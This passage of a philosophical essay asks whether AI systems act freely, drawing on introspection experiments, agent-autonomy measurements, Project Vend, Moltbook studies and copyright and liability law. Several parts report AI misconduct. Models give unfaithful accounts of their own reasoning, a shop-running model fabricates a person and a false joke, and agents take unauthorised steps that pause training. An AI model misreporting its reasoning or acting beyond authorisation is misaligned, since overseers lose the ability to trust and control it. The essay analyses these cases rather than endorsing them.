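He obtained a pattern for each of 50 words, injected it, and asked the question. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreement. Some failures were odd, such as when the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm.

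In a second experiment, on intentions, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident, but it often accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the answer. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect, so whether the model accepted the word depended partly on its state before the word appeared. This is some evidence that models can regard outputs as their own, a capacity Keshet thinks transformers lack. But the model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, so it could recognise a planned word and still be wrong about where the plan came from.

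Other researchers have found that openly available models can also detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms under several prompts. The ability was absent before post-training, as the base version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In the trained version, some features respond to an injection by suppressing others that would produce the answer "No". Training also seems to hide part of the ability, since removing the pattern behind refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

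The wording of the prompt matters a great deal in some models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection had a negligible effect on a model's answers by default. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its internal states, the model detected 39.9 per cent of injections, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent of trials.

Models may also detect very little. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that they detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess a common word such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and for naming it, which fits this view. To answer for the £45 ticket, the system would need to identify what led it to buy that ticket, not just detect that something was unusual.

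### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the model combined the two results. Asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

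This explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. The written steps apparently contained results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. Yet Lindsey and colleagues describe cases where written reasoning does not match the process that produced the answer. In the ticket example, a researcher could delete the remark about travel plans, or keep it and replace the internal state for "uncertain" with the one for "firm", and see which change altered the purchase.

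Models can sometimes report quite accurately what drives their choices. Lindsey cites experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to choose between options by giving randomly selected weights to the options' features. The models could then state these weights without observing their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

An unfaithful explanation weakens the claim that a system acts for reasons. The stated reason no longer counts as evidence, which is a serious problem for Hooker's view that an action needs a rationale the agent can give. The mismatch also suggests that the system cannot properly answer for what it did, because anyone who disputes the stated reason is disputing something that played no part in the act. But the system may still have had a reason. Claude used a sound method to add 36 and 59, although it described a different one,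 and a crow can drop a nut to crack it without describing anything.

People also give sincere explanations that are wrong. A shopper may take a jar because it is at eye level and say she chose it for the flavour. Patients with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual system, can guess an object's location more accurately than chance while reporting that they see nothing. We do not conclude that the shopper never acts for reasons, partly because many of her other explanations match what she does next. If she says she avoids nuts because of an allergy, she will probably put back a jar that turns out to contain them. A chatbot would need a similar record, and a 20 per cent detection rate in a highly artificial task is not enough to establish one.

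### What Searle could still say

Searle could accept all these results. The man in the Chinese room could replace "spider" with "ant" by following one more rule that told him to exchange certain numbers. He would then hand back "6" instead of "8", and he still wouldn't know that the question was about animals. Searle could add that "spider" is the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers, so any aboutness the pattern has is derived.

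However, the pattern led the model to the number of a spider's legs before anyone had labelled it, because training had given it that role. The label therefore does not explain why the swap works. On Dretske's account, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's, a learned role of this kind can help give a state its content. The swap also produces an apparent mistake, since the model answers a question about spiders as if it were about ants. Whether the model misrepresents the spider depends on whether the state's function is to track animals or only to predict words, and the swap is compatible with both.

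The experiments therefore reveal much of the causal structure that functionalists look for, and they make it harder to picture the room as containing only a man and some paper. They cannot show whether that structure is enough for meaning. Gurnee and colleagues say their results are not relevant to theories on which consciousness depends on the brain's biology or physical structure. Searle held such a theory and tied meaning to consciousness, so persuading him would require evidence that computer chips share the relevant causal powers of brains. Swapping patterns of numbers doesn't provide that evidence, because the swap would have the same result on any hardware that ran the program, including his water pipes.

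## Agents in use: who starts and directs what they do

Researchers arranged the settings for all the experiments on model internals. In ordinary use, agent systems face choices that nobody set up for them, so observers can ask how much they do on their own initiative. The ticket system seems to show little, since it searched for fares only because a user asked for a ticket and would otherwise have done nothing. One could conclude that a system that acts only when prompted is not a free agent, however well it chooses once it has started.

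### Playing and raking leaves

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, develops this objection for self-driving cars and military robots. He accepts that they are agents. A self-driving car pursues a destination, adjusts to what its sensors detect and follows the traffic rules. But somebody can always stop the car, take over or change its software, so he calls its agency supervised and deferential.

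An agent can be supervised and still act on its own. Nyholm compares a small child who plays with her toys while her parents watch with one who rakes leaves because a parent told him to. The first child acts on her own, while the second takes part in a collaboration that the parent starts and directs, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car resembles the second child because the traveller picks the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how the car should drive. Nyholm concludes that people initiate, supervise and manage what such machines do, and that people are responsible for it.

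On this view, buying the £45 ticket was the system's contribution to the user's project. She never mentioned refunds, just as a parent who asks a child to rake the leaves doesn't say which corner to start in. Calling this collaboration may even overstate the system's role, since the child knows whose garden it is and could refuse to help. If the ticket system understands nothing, the user is no more collaborating with it than she would be with a lawnmower.

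### Dormant agency

List replies that a system needs free will only while it is making choices. Between tasks its agency may be dormant, like that of a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He considers initiative a matter of degree, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

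What sets a system going matters little to whether it is free. A person woken by an alarm is no less free afterwards. Engineers can also remove the need for a prompt by adding a timer, but that wouldn't make an AI system free, just as it doesn't make a central heating system free.

The comparison with hibernation is weaker for goals. A bear wakes up hungry and looks for food without being told. An agent system resumes with whatever goals its instructions and memory contain, so if the operator replaced those files overnight, it would probably start work on something else.

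Nyholm and List could agree on every fact about the ticket purchase, so watching more purchases would not settle their disagreement. An observer would have to vary the system's instructions and see whether its aims stayed the same. If its aims changed whenever its instructions did, the system would resemble the child raking leaves. To resemble the child with the toys, it would have to pursue the same aim under different operators, return to that aim without any reminder in its files, and sometimes put it before the assigned task. List's drone would fail this test because the military chose its task. List could reply that his definition never required agents to originate their aims, and the remaining dispute would then be whether freedom requires them to.

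### How long agents work without help

The best-known measure of what agent systems can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, run models on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

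METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

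A horizon of a week refers to how long the task takes people, not how long the model worked alone, and the model may need far less time. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a range from 5 to 66 hours. He adds that the tasks behind these figures were well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involved dealing with other agents.

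METR's update includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research, where nobody selects tasks because they are easy to score. In September 2026, OpenAI reviewed six months of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) reports that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents succeeded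 entirely on their own.

| Human time for the task | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

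OpenAI's figures suggest that the horizon, which METR defines as the task length at which agents succeed half the time, is a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The comparison is rough because researchers' daily tasks are messier than METR's and depend on more context. For the same reason, OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how independently agents work in practice.

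Anthropic published a different measure in September 2026, grading its AI research work from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work was at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No work had reached level 5, where Claude would also identify the problem and decide what needed doing. Anthropic derived these figures from its internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

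### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In reports like these, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it works for some time without human help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how much autonomy people "grant" their agents. "Grant" is the right verb for this sense of autonomy, because a manager who lets a system work uninterrupted for an afternoon can withdraw that permission at any moment. Autonomy in Kant's sense is the capacity to act on a law that one's own reason supplies, and nobody can grant a system that capacity by leaving it unsupervised.

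A system can work unsupervised without governing itself, as a dishwasher does for two hours. An accountant, by contrast, can make up her own mind while her employer watches. Agents described as unsupervised may also still be monitored. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

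People also still choose most of the goals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers set the priorities and that agents rarely did high-level planning. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's Claude is much worse at judging which problems are worth solving than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Closing this gap would not necessarily make Claude self-governing. A system could become excellent at choosing research problems and still choose them for the company's purposes, much as the ticket system chooses fares.

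### A model in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message customers, and email people at Andon Labs when the shelves needed restocking. Anthropic thus set the goal and gave the model latitude in how to pursue it, as in List's example of the drone.

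The model found suppliers for unusual products, but it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it started selling metal cubes, at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving discounts. After one of them questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

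The model does not seem to have had a stable aim of its own here, or even to have consistently pursued the aim it had been given. A shopkeeper who wanted a profit would have remembered why the discounts were a bad idea. The shop ran for a month without a manager, but customers prompted the model all day, and much of what it did began as their suggestion.

In one episode, without anyone suggesting it, the model described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It eventually explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, although nobody had played one. This behaviour looks much more like a malfunction than a choice. Acting unprompted is therefore weak evidence of freedom unless the action also makes sense given something the system is trying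 to do.

The trial used an older model, and newer Claude models later ran the shop with fewer losses. Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to stricter procedures that gave the models more direction, such as checking costs before quoting a price.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, and declare humanity obsolete. Many commentators saw this as an example of what agents do when people leave them alone.

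People had shaped the agents from the start. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave much more latitude than others. One configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for the agent to start conversations, act on its own judgement and not wait for human input. When such an agent opens a discussion, it is taking the initiative because it was instructed to.

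Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of agents' posts to try to distinguish those prompted by humans from those that weren't. Moltbook agents normally check the forum on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any time, which makes its posting less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, with the same average, give 1.3.

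Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as under human influence (a ratio above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the forum, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posts about "my human" echoed a file in which the platform suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

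The classification behind these percentages is uncertain. An agent might post irregularly because its server failed or because little on the forum matched its interests. Li found no link between the timing of posts and either their content or the accounts of the agents' owners, so the main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li says that agents under human influence came back first, but this conflicts with Li's explanation elsewhere that autonomous posting rose because scheduled agents resumed before their operators returned. Even if the method works perfectly, "autonomous" here means only that an agent posts on the schedule its operator configured.

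*Form Without Function* (2026) comes closer to the test that could separate Nyholm's view from List's, because it compares agents' behaviour before and after changes to their instructions. Strict rules altered how much agents posted, commented and upvoted almost overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities persisted through the changes. The study attributes these traits to the underlying models, but none of them is an aim. The agents also rarely argued with one another, and information from the forum seldom spread beyond it.

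*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports a possible exception. After an agent's post received many upvotes, the agent posted more often, and its later posts drifted away from the personality its operator had written. The agents may have been seeking approval, an aim that may not have been in their files. But a language model also tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so an agent that could see its popular posts might simply have written more posts like them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing agents the same posts with the upvote counts removed.

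### Departing from instructions

In 2026 agents also took steps that their operators had not authorised, and OpenAI paused some training as a result, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Nyholm's account does not cover these steps, because he sets aside cases in which people lose control of a machine. The steps do not by themselves show that the agents are free, since people can also lose control of a machine that decides nothing, such as a lorry whose brakes fail.

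A system can also frustrate people's wishes by doing exactly what they said. Suppose the company tells the ticket system to minimise the money users lose on cancelled trips. The system could do this by never buying a ticket. The user would complain that it had ignored her, but it would have followed the company's instruction, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote it. The same can happen in training, when the reward favours something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

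However, a badly specified goal does not by itself rule out freedom. If training accidentally gave a system a lasting desire for approval, we would still have to ask whether the system could weigh that desire against other reasons, just as we would for values that developers instil on purpose.

A system's departure from its instructions would be better evidence of freedom if it responded to the reasons for and against departing. Suppose the ticket company ordered its system to recommend whichever fare paid the most commission. The system might refuse, tell the company that this would cost users money, and keep refusing however the company worded the order. If it complied once the company agreed to refund users the difference, its refusal would have depended on the harm to users and not on the word "commission". Researchers would still have to examine the model to learn whether concern for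 users produced the refusal. They would also have to examine a system that obeyed, because people who obey often have their own reasons for doing so.

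## What people and courts attribute to AI systems

People usually decide whether an AI system meant to do something before anyone has examined the model. A user who finds the £45 charge on her card may blame the system, the company or herself, and if she sued, a court would have to decide who was responsible for the purchase. Psychologists have studied how people attribute intent and blame, and judges and legislators have begun to set rules for assigning responsibility.

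### Robots in a supermarket aisle

A few years before ChatGPT appeared, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, asked students at Georgia State University to imagine humanoid robots that only an X-ray could distinguish from people. One robot catches its hand in a car door, yells, and guards the hand until someone can fix it. Another stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute with two boxes of cereal, then puts one back and keeps the other. A control group read about human beings who did the same things. The students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 7. Eight of the statements were about free will, such as that the robots can make choices and that what they do is up to them.

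The 324 students in the analysis ascribed much less free will to the robots than to the people, although both behaved in exactly the same way. Someone who judged agency by behaviour alone would have rated them equally, so the students' assumptions about the robots' insides must have mattered. But the average ratings for the robots were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the students were unsure rather than convinced that robots cannot be free.

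Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that engineers had programmed them in advance with everything they needed. Which description students read had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. Turing and Dretske both thought it mattered whether a machine had learned what it knows. The students may have disagreed, or, as Nahmias and colleagues suggest, a few sentences may not have been enough to stop them from thinking of robots as preprogrammed.

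In a second experiment, with 278 students in the analysis, some read that the robots really feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, while others read that the robots only appear to.

| What the students rated | Increase when the robots were conscious (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Sensations | 0.91 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and sadness | 0.59 |
| Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret | 0.40 |
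| Free will | 0.31 |
| Moral responsibility | None detectable |
| Reasoning and reflection | None detectable |
| Understanding of other minds | None detectable |

The effect on free will was small and only just statistically significant. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* relies on these findings to argue that strong free will requires consciousness and emotion. A shift of a third of a point gives that argument little support, because it shows only that consciousness makes some difference to people's answers, not that they treat it as a requirement.

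An earlier experiment by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd had a clearer result. His participants read about Sal, a robot who finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. They tended to call Sal free and responsible if told that such robots were conscious, and tended not to if told they were not. Shepherd also described the unconscious robots as not consciously deliberating about what to do, a detail that Nahmias and colleagues left out of their description. Some of his participants may therefore have been responding to a lack of deliberation rather than a lack of feeling.

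Nahmias and colleagues think emotion explains their result. When they controlled for how much emotion each student ascribed to the robots, the effect of the description on ratings of free will fell from 0.31 points to almost nothing. Ratings of sensations, such as experiencing the smell of food, did not help predict ratings of free will. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that people associate freedom with caring about what happens, and that caring requires feeling.

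This is plausible, but the students rated emotions and free will in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot show which judgement influenced the other. Someone who already believed that a robot was free might find it easier to imagine the robot feeling guilty. In other experiments, telling people whether an agent's behaviour was deterministically caused changed how conscious they thought it was, partly by changing their judgements about its agency. The two kinds of judgement probably influence each other.

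### Feeling, planning and the wording of questions

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate experience, the capacity to sense and feel, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) traces the distinction to a 2007 survey in which people rated the mental faculties of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. "Agency" here refers only to perceived agency, so a robot can score highly without being an agent in any of the philosophers' senses.

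It is not clear whether perceived agency or perceived experience matters more for moral judgement. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* emphasises perceived experience in people's moral attributions to AI systems. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more as they judge humans when they see more agency in them, but not when they see more experience. These results may not conflict, since judging what a machine did is different from judging what sort of moral being it is. Experiments have also compared the effects of describing AI systems as sentient and as autonomous. Describing them as sentient changed people's reactions more on average, and it increased perceived autonomy more than describing them as autonomous increased perceived sentience.

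Small changes in wording can also affect what a survey measures. A survey of 25 people in Spain described John sitting in his self-driving car. Participants answered yes or no to "Did John act freely?" when he was touching the steering wheel, and to "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" when he wasn't. They attributed freedom to John more consistently than to the car. The sample is too small to represent the public, and someone could reasonably say that the car acted freely and mean only that nobody was steering it.

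Most of these participants judged imaginary or unfamiliar machines. People who talk to a chatbot every day may respond differently. *Behaviourism's Revenge* (Shevlin, 2025) observes that users increasingly ascribe mental states to AI systems, sometimes playfully and sometimes sincerely. A user who says that her chatbot "wanted to cheer me up" may believe it, or may be speaking as she would about a car that "refuses" to start. Even if more users came to believe it, that would not show that the systems had changed in the relevant way, because the belief would also spread if chatbots merely became better company.

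### What laypeople and philosophers say about determinism

Experimental philosophers have asked people about determinism for many years, mostly without mentioning machines. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) describes a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including Mia's decision to have a bagel for breakfast. Most people say that nobody in such a universe could be morally responsible for anything. According to *Freedom and Chance* (Carstensen, 2021), the ordinary idea of free will conflicts with determinism but not with chance. On that view, giving a chatbot truly random numbers would remove one obstacle to its freedom. However, Kokko's version of the luck objection implies that random numbers would only weaken the chatbot's response to reasons.

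However, people who give these answers probably haven't understood determinism. Participants tell experimenters that actions in the deterministic universe don't depend on what people believe and value, but determinism does not imply this. Even if Mia's universe is deterministic, her liking for bagels is among the causes of her breakfast. The participants have apparently imagined a universe in which beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do, and a compatibilist would agree that nobody there is free.

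Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, treat this as a general problem for the method and doubt that such judgements bear much on the metaphysics of free will. Other researchers have reduced the errors by explaining determinism with videos. One could also argue that experimenters should leave the misunderstanding uncorrected, because it is part of how people think. That is a fair defence of the studies as psychology, but leaving it uncorrected makes them worse evidence about freedom, because an opinion that depends on a mistake about determinism does not show what determinism rules out.

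The same mistake may be behind the claim that a chatbot cannot choose anything because it is only running an algorithm. People who say this may be assuming that if the computation produces the output, something like a goal or a plan cannot also affect it. The experiments on planned rhymes count against that assumption, since changing the planned word changed the line.

People are more willing to attribute free will to someone whose actions have causes when researchers describe particular causes. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that free will would require complete independence from outside influences. Researchers tested whether laypeople share this conception by describing people whose actions were influenced by preferences, genetic traits, brain function or advertising. In all four cases, most participants said that the person had free will. Most denied it only in a fifth case,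 in which a drug made the person compliant. Someone who shares these intuitions would presumably ask whether training affects a model more as advertising affects a shopper or as the drug affects its victim. This question is close to the dispute about Beth and her brainwashers.

Philosophers are divided too. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers who responded described themselves as compatibilists. Philosophers have considered the arguments, so their opinion deserves more weight than a first reaction to a vignette. But many informed respondents disagreed, and the question was not about AI. A compatibilist can still hold that no chatbot is free because none responds to reasons in the right way.

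Surveys are good evidence about what people mean by "free will", but they cannot show whether a machine has the feelings or goals that people think free will requires. Two hundred years ago, a survey would probably have found that most people used the word "fish" for whales, but it could not have settled whether whales have lungs.

### A picture without an author

In *Maurice v. Judd* (1818), a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. A state law required the inspection of fish oil, and a merchant had refused to pay for the inspection of his whale oil. The jury decided against him, but its verdict settled only what the law counted as fish oil, not how zoologists should classify whales. Courts now classify the outputs of AI systems in a similar way, because they have to decide who owns a picture or pays for an injury before philosophers settle whether AI systems are free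 agents.

The leading American case on authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". As Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts, he wrote on the application "Created autonomously by machine", listed his Creativity Machine as the sole author, and claimed only to own the copyright. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that copyright protects a work only if its original author is human.

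The Copyright Act does not define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out, so the judges looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, for instance, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. These rules make little sense for a machine. The judges also assumed that machines have no intentions, but the other provisions would have led to the same result without this.

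Thaler asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and on 2 March 2026 it declined. The court gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Its refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing it. The Supreme Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

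Thaler's case was unusually simple because he did not claim to be the author. Most people who use an image generator want the copyright for themselves. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to make her the author of the output. She can still have copyright in her own contribution, for example if she edits the picture creatively or if a drawing she supplied remains visible in it. The user who asked for a poem about rain would therefore have no copyright in the eight lines, though she might acquire some by rewriting half of them. Reaching this result does not require answering Kant's question of whether the poem is a work or an effect.

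European copyright law seems at first to come closer to free will. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that copyright protects a work if it reflects its author's personality through "free and creative choices". In *Painer* (2011), a case about a portrait photograph, the court said that a photographer can make such choices in the background, pose, lighting and framing. In a 2012 case about football fixture lists, it said that a work does not meet the test if technical considerations, rules or constraints leave no room for creative freedom.

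"Free" in this test means that no such constraint dictated the result. A photographer in a deterministic universe would pass as easily as one in ours, because the rules of photography would still leave her a choice of pose. The rules of English also left the chatbot free, in this limited sense, to write about a slate roof instead of a tin one. To count as the text's author, the chatbot would need a personality that its choice of tin expressed, and the court developed that requirement with human beings in mind.

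American courts have also denied authors' rights to animals that are better candidates for agency than the Creativity Machine. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naruto, a macaque who had taken photographs of himself with an unattended camera, could not sue for copyright infringement. The judges did not have to consider whether Naruto had pressed the shutter on purpose. Under the present rules, proof that he had, or that some AI system had free will in List's sense, would not make either one an author.

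### The defence that the system did it

When an AI system injures someone, courts have to decide whether anybody is liable to compensate her, whereas a picture can go without an author. A company might argue that it should not have to pay because its system acted autonomously. List's critics in Tehran worried that talk of free will would encourage this excuse.

*Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which California's governor signed on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts reports that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes it as narrow.

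The rule does not make a company liable for everything its system does. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. Suppose the ticket system booked the wrong day for a user in California and she missed a job interview. The company could not defend itself by saying the system picked the date on its own. It could still try to show that a strike had stopped all the trains on the day of the interview, so she would have missed it anyway.

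Foreseeability will be harder to separate from the forbidden defence. A company might say that nobody could have predicted what the system would do, which is often what people mean when they call a system autonomous. Depending on the facts, a court could answer that a company that releases a system it knows is unpredictable can foresee that something will go wrong, even if it cannot foresee what.

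The statute's definition of artificial intelligence says that such systems vary in their level of autonomy, and the statute only prevents defendants from using that autonomy as an excuse. This rule is compatible with any view of whether the ticket system is a free agent, since a company can owe compensation for a free agent's mistakes as well as for a tool's.

Courts can settle questions of copyright and compensation without deciding whether a system is free, because neither depends on what the system intended. Most serious crimes, however, require a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors can usually look for it in the people who built or used the system, but to charge the system itself, they would have to prove that it intended the harm. Surveys and rules about who pays would not help them do that, so they would need evidence of what led the system to act.
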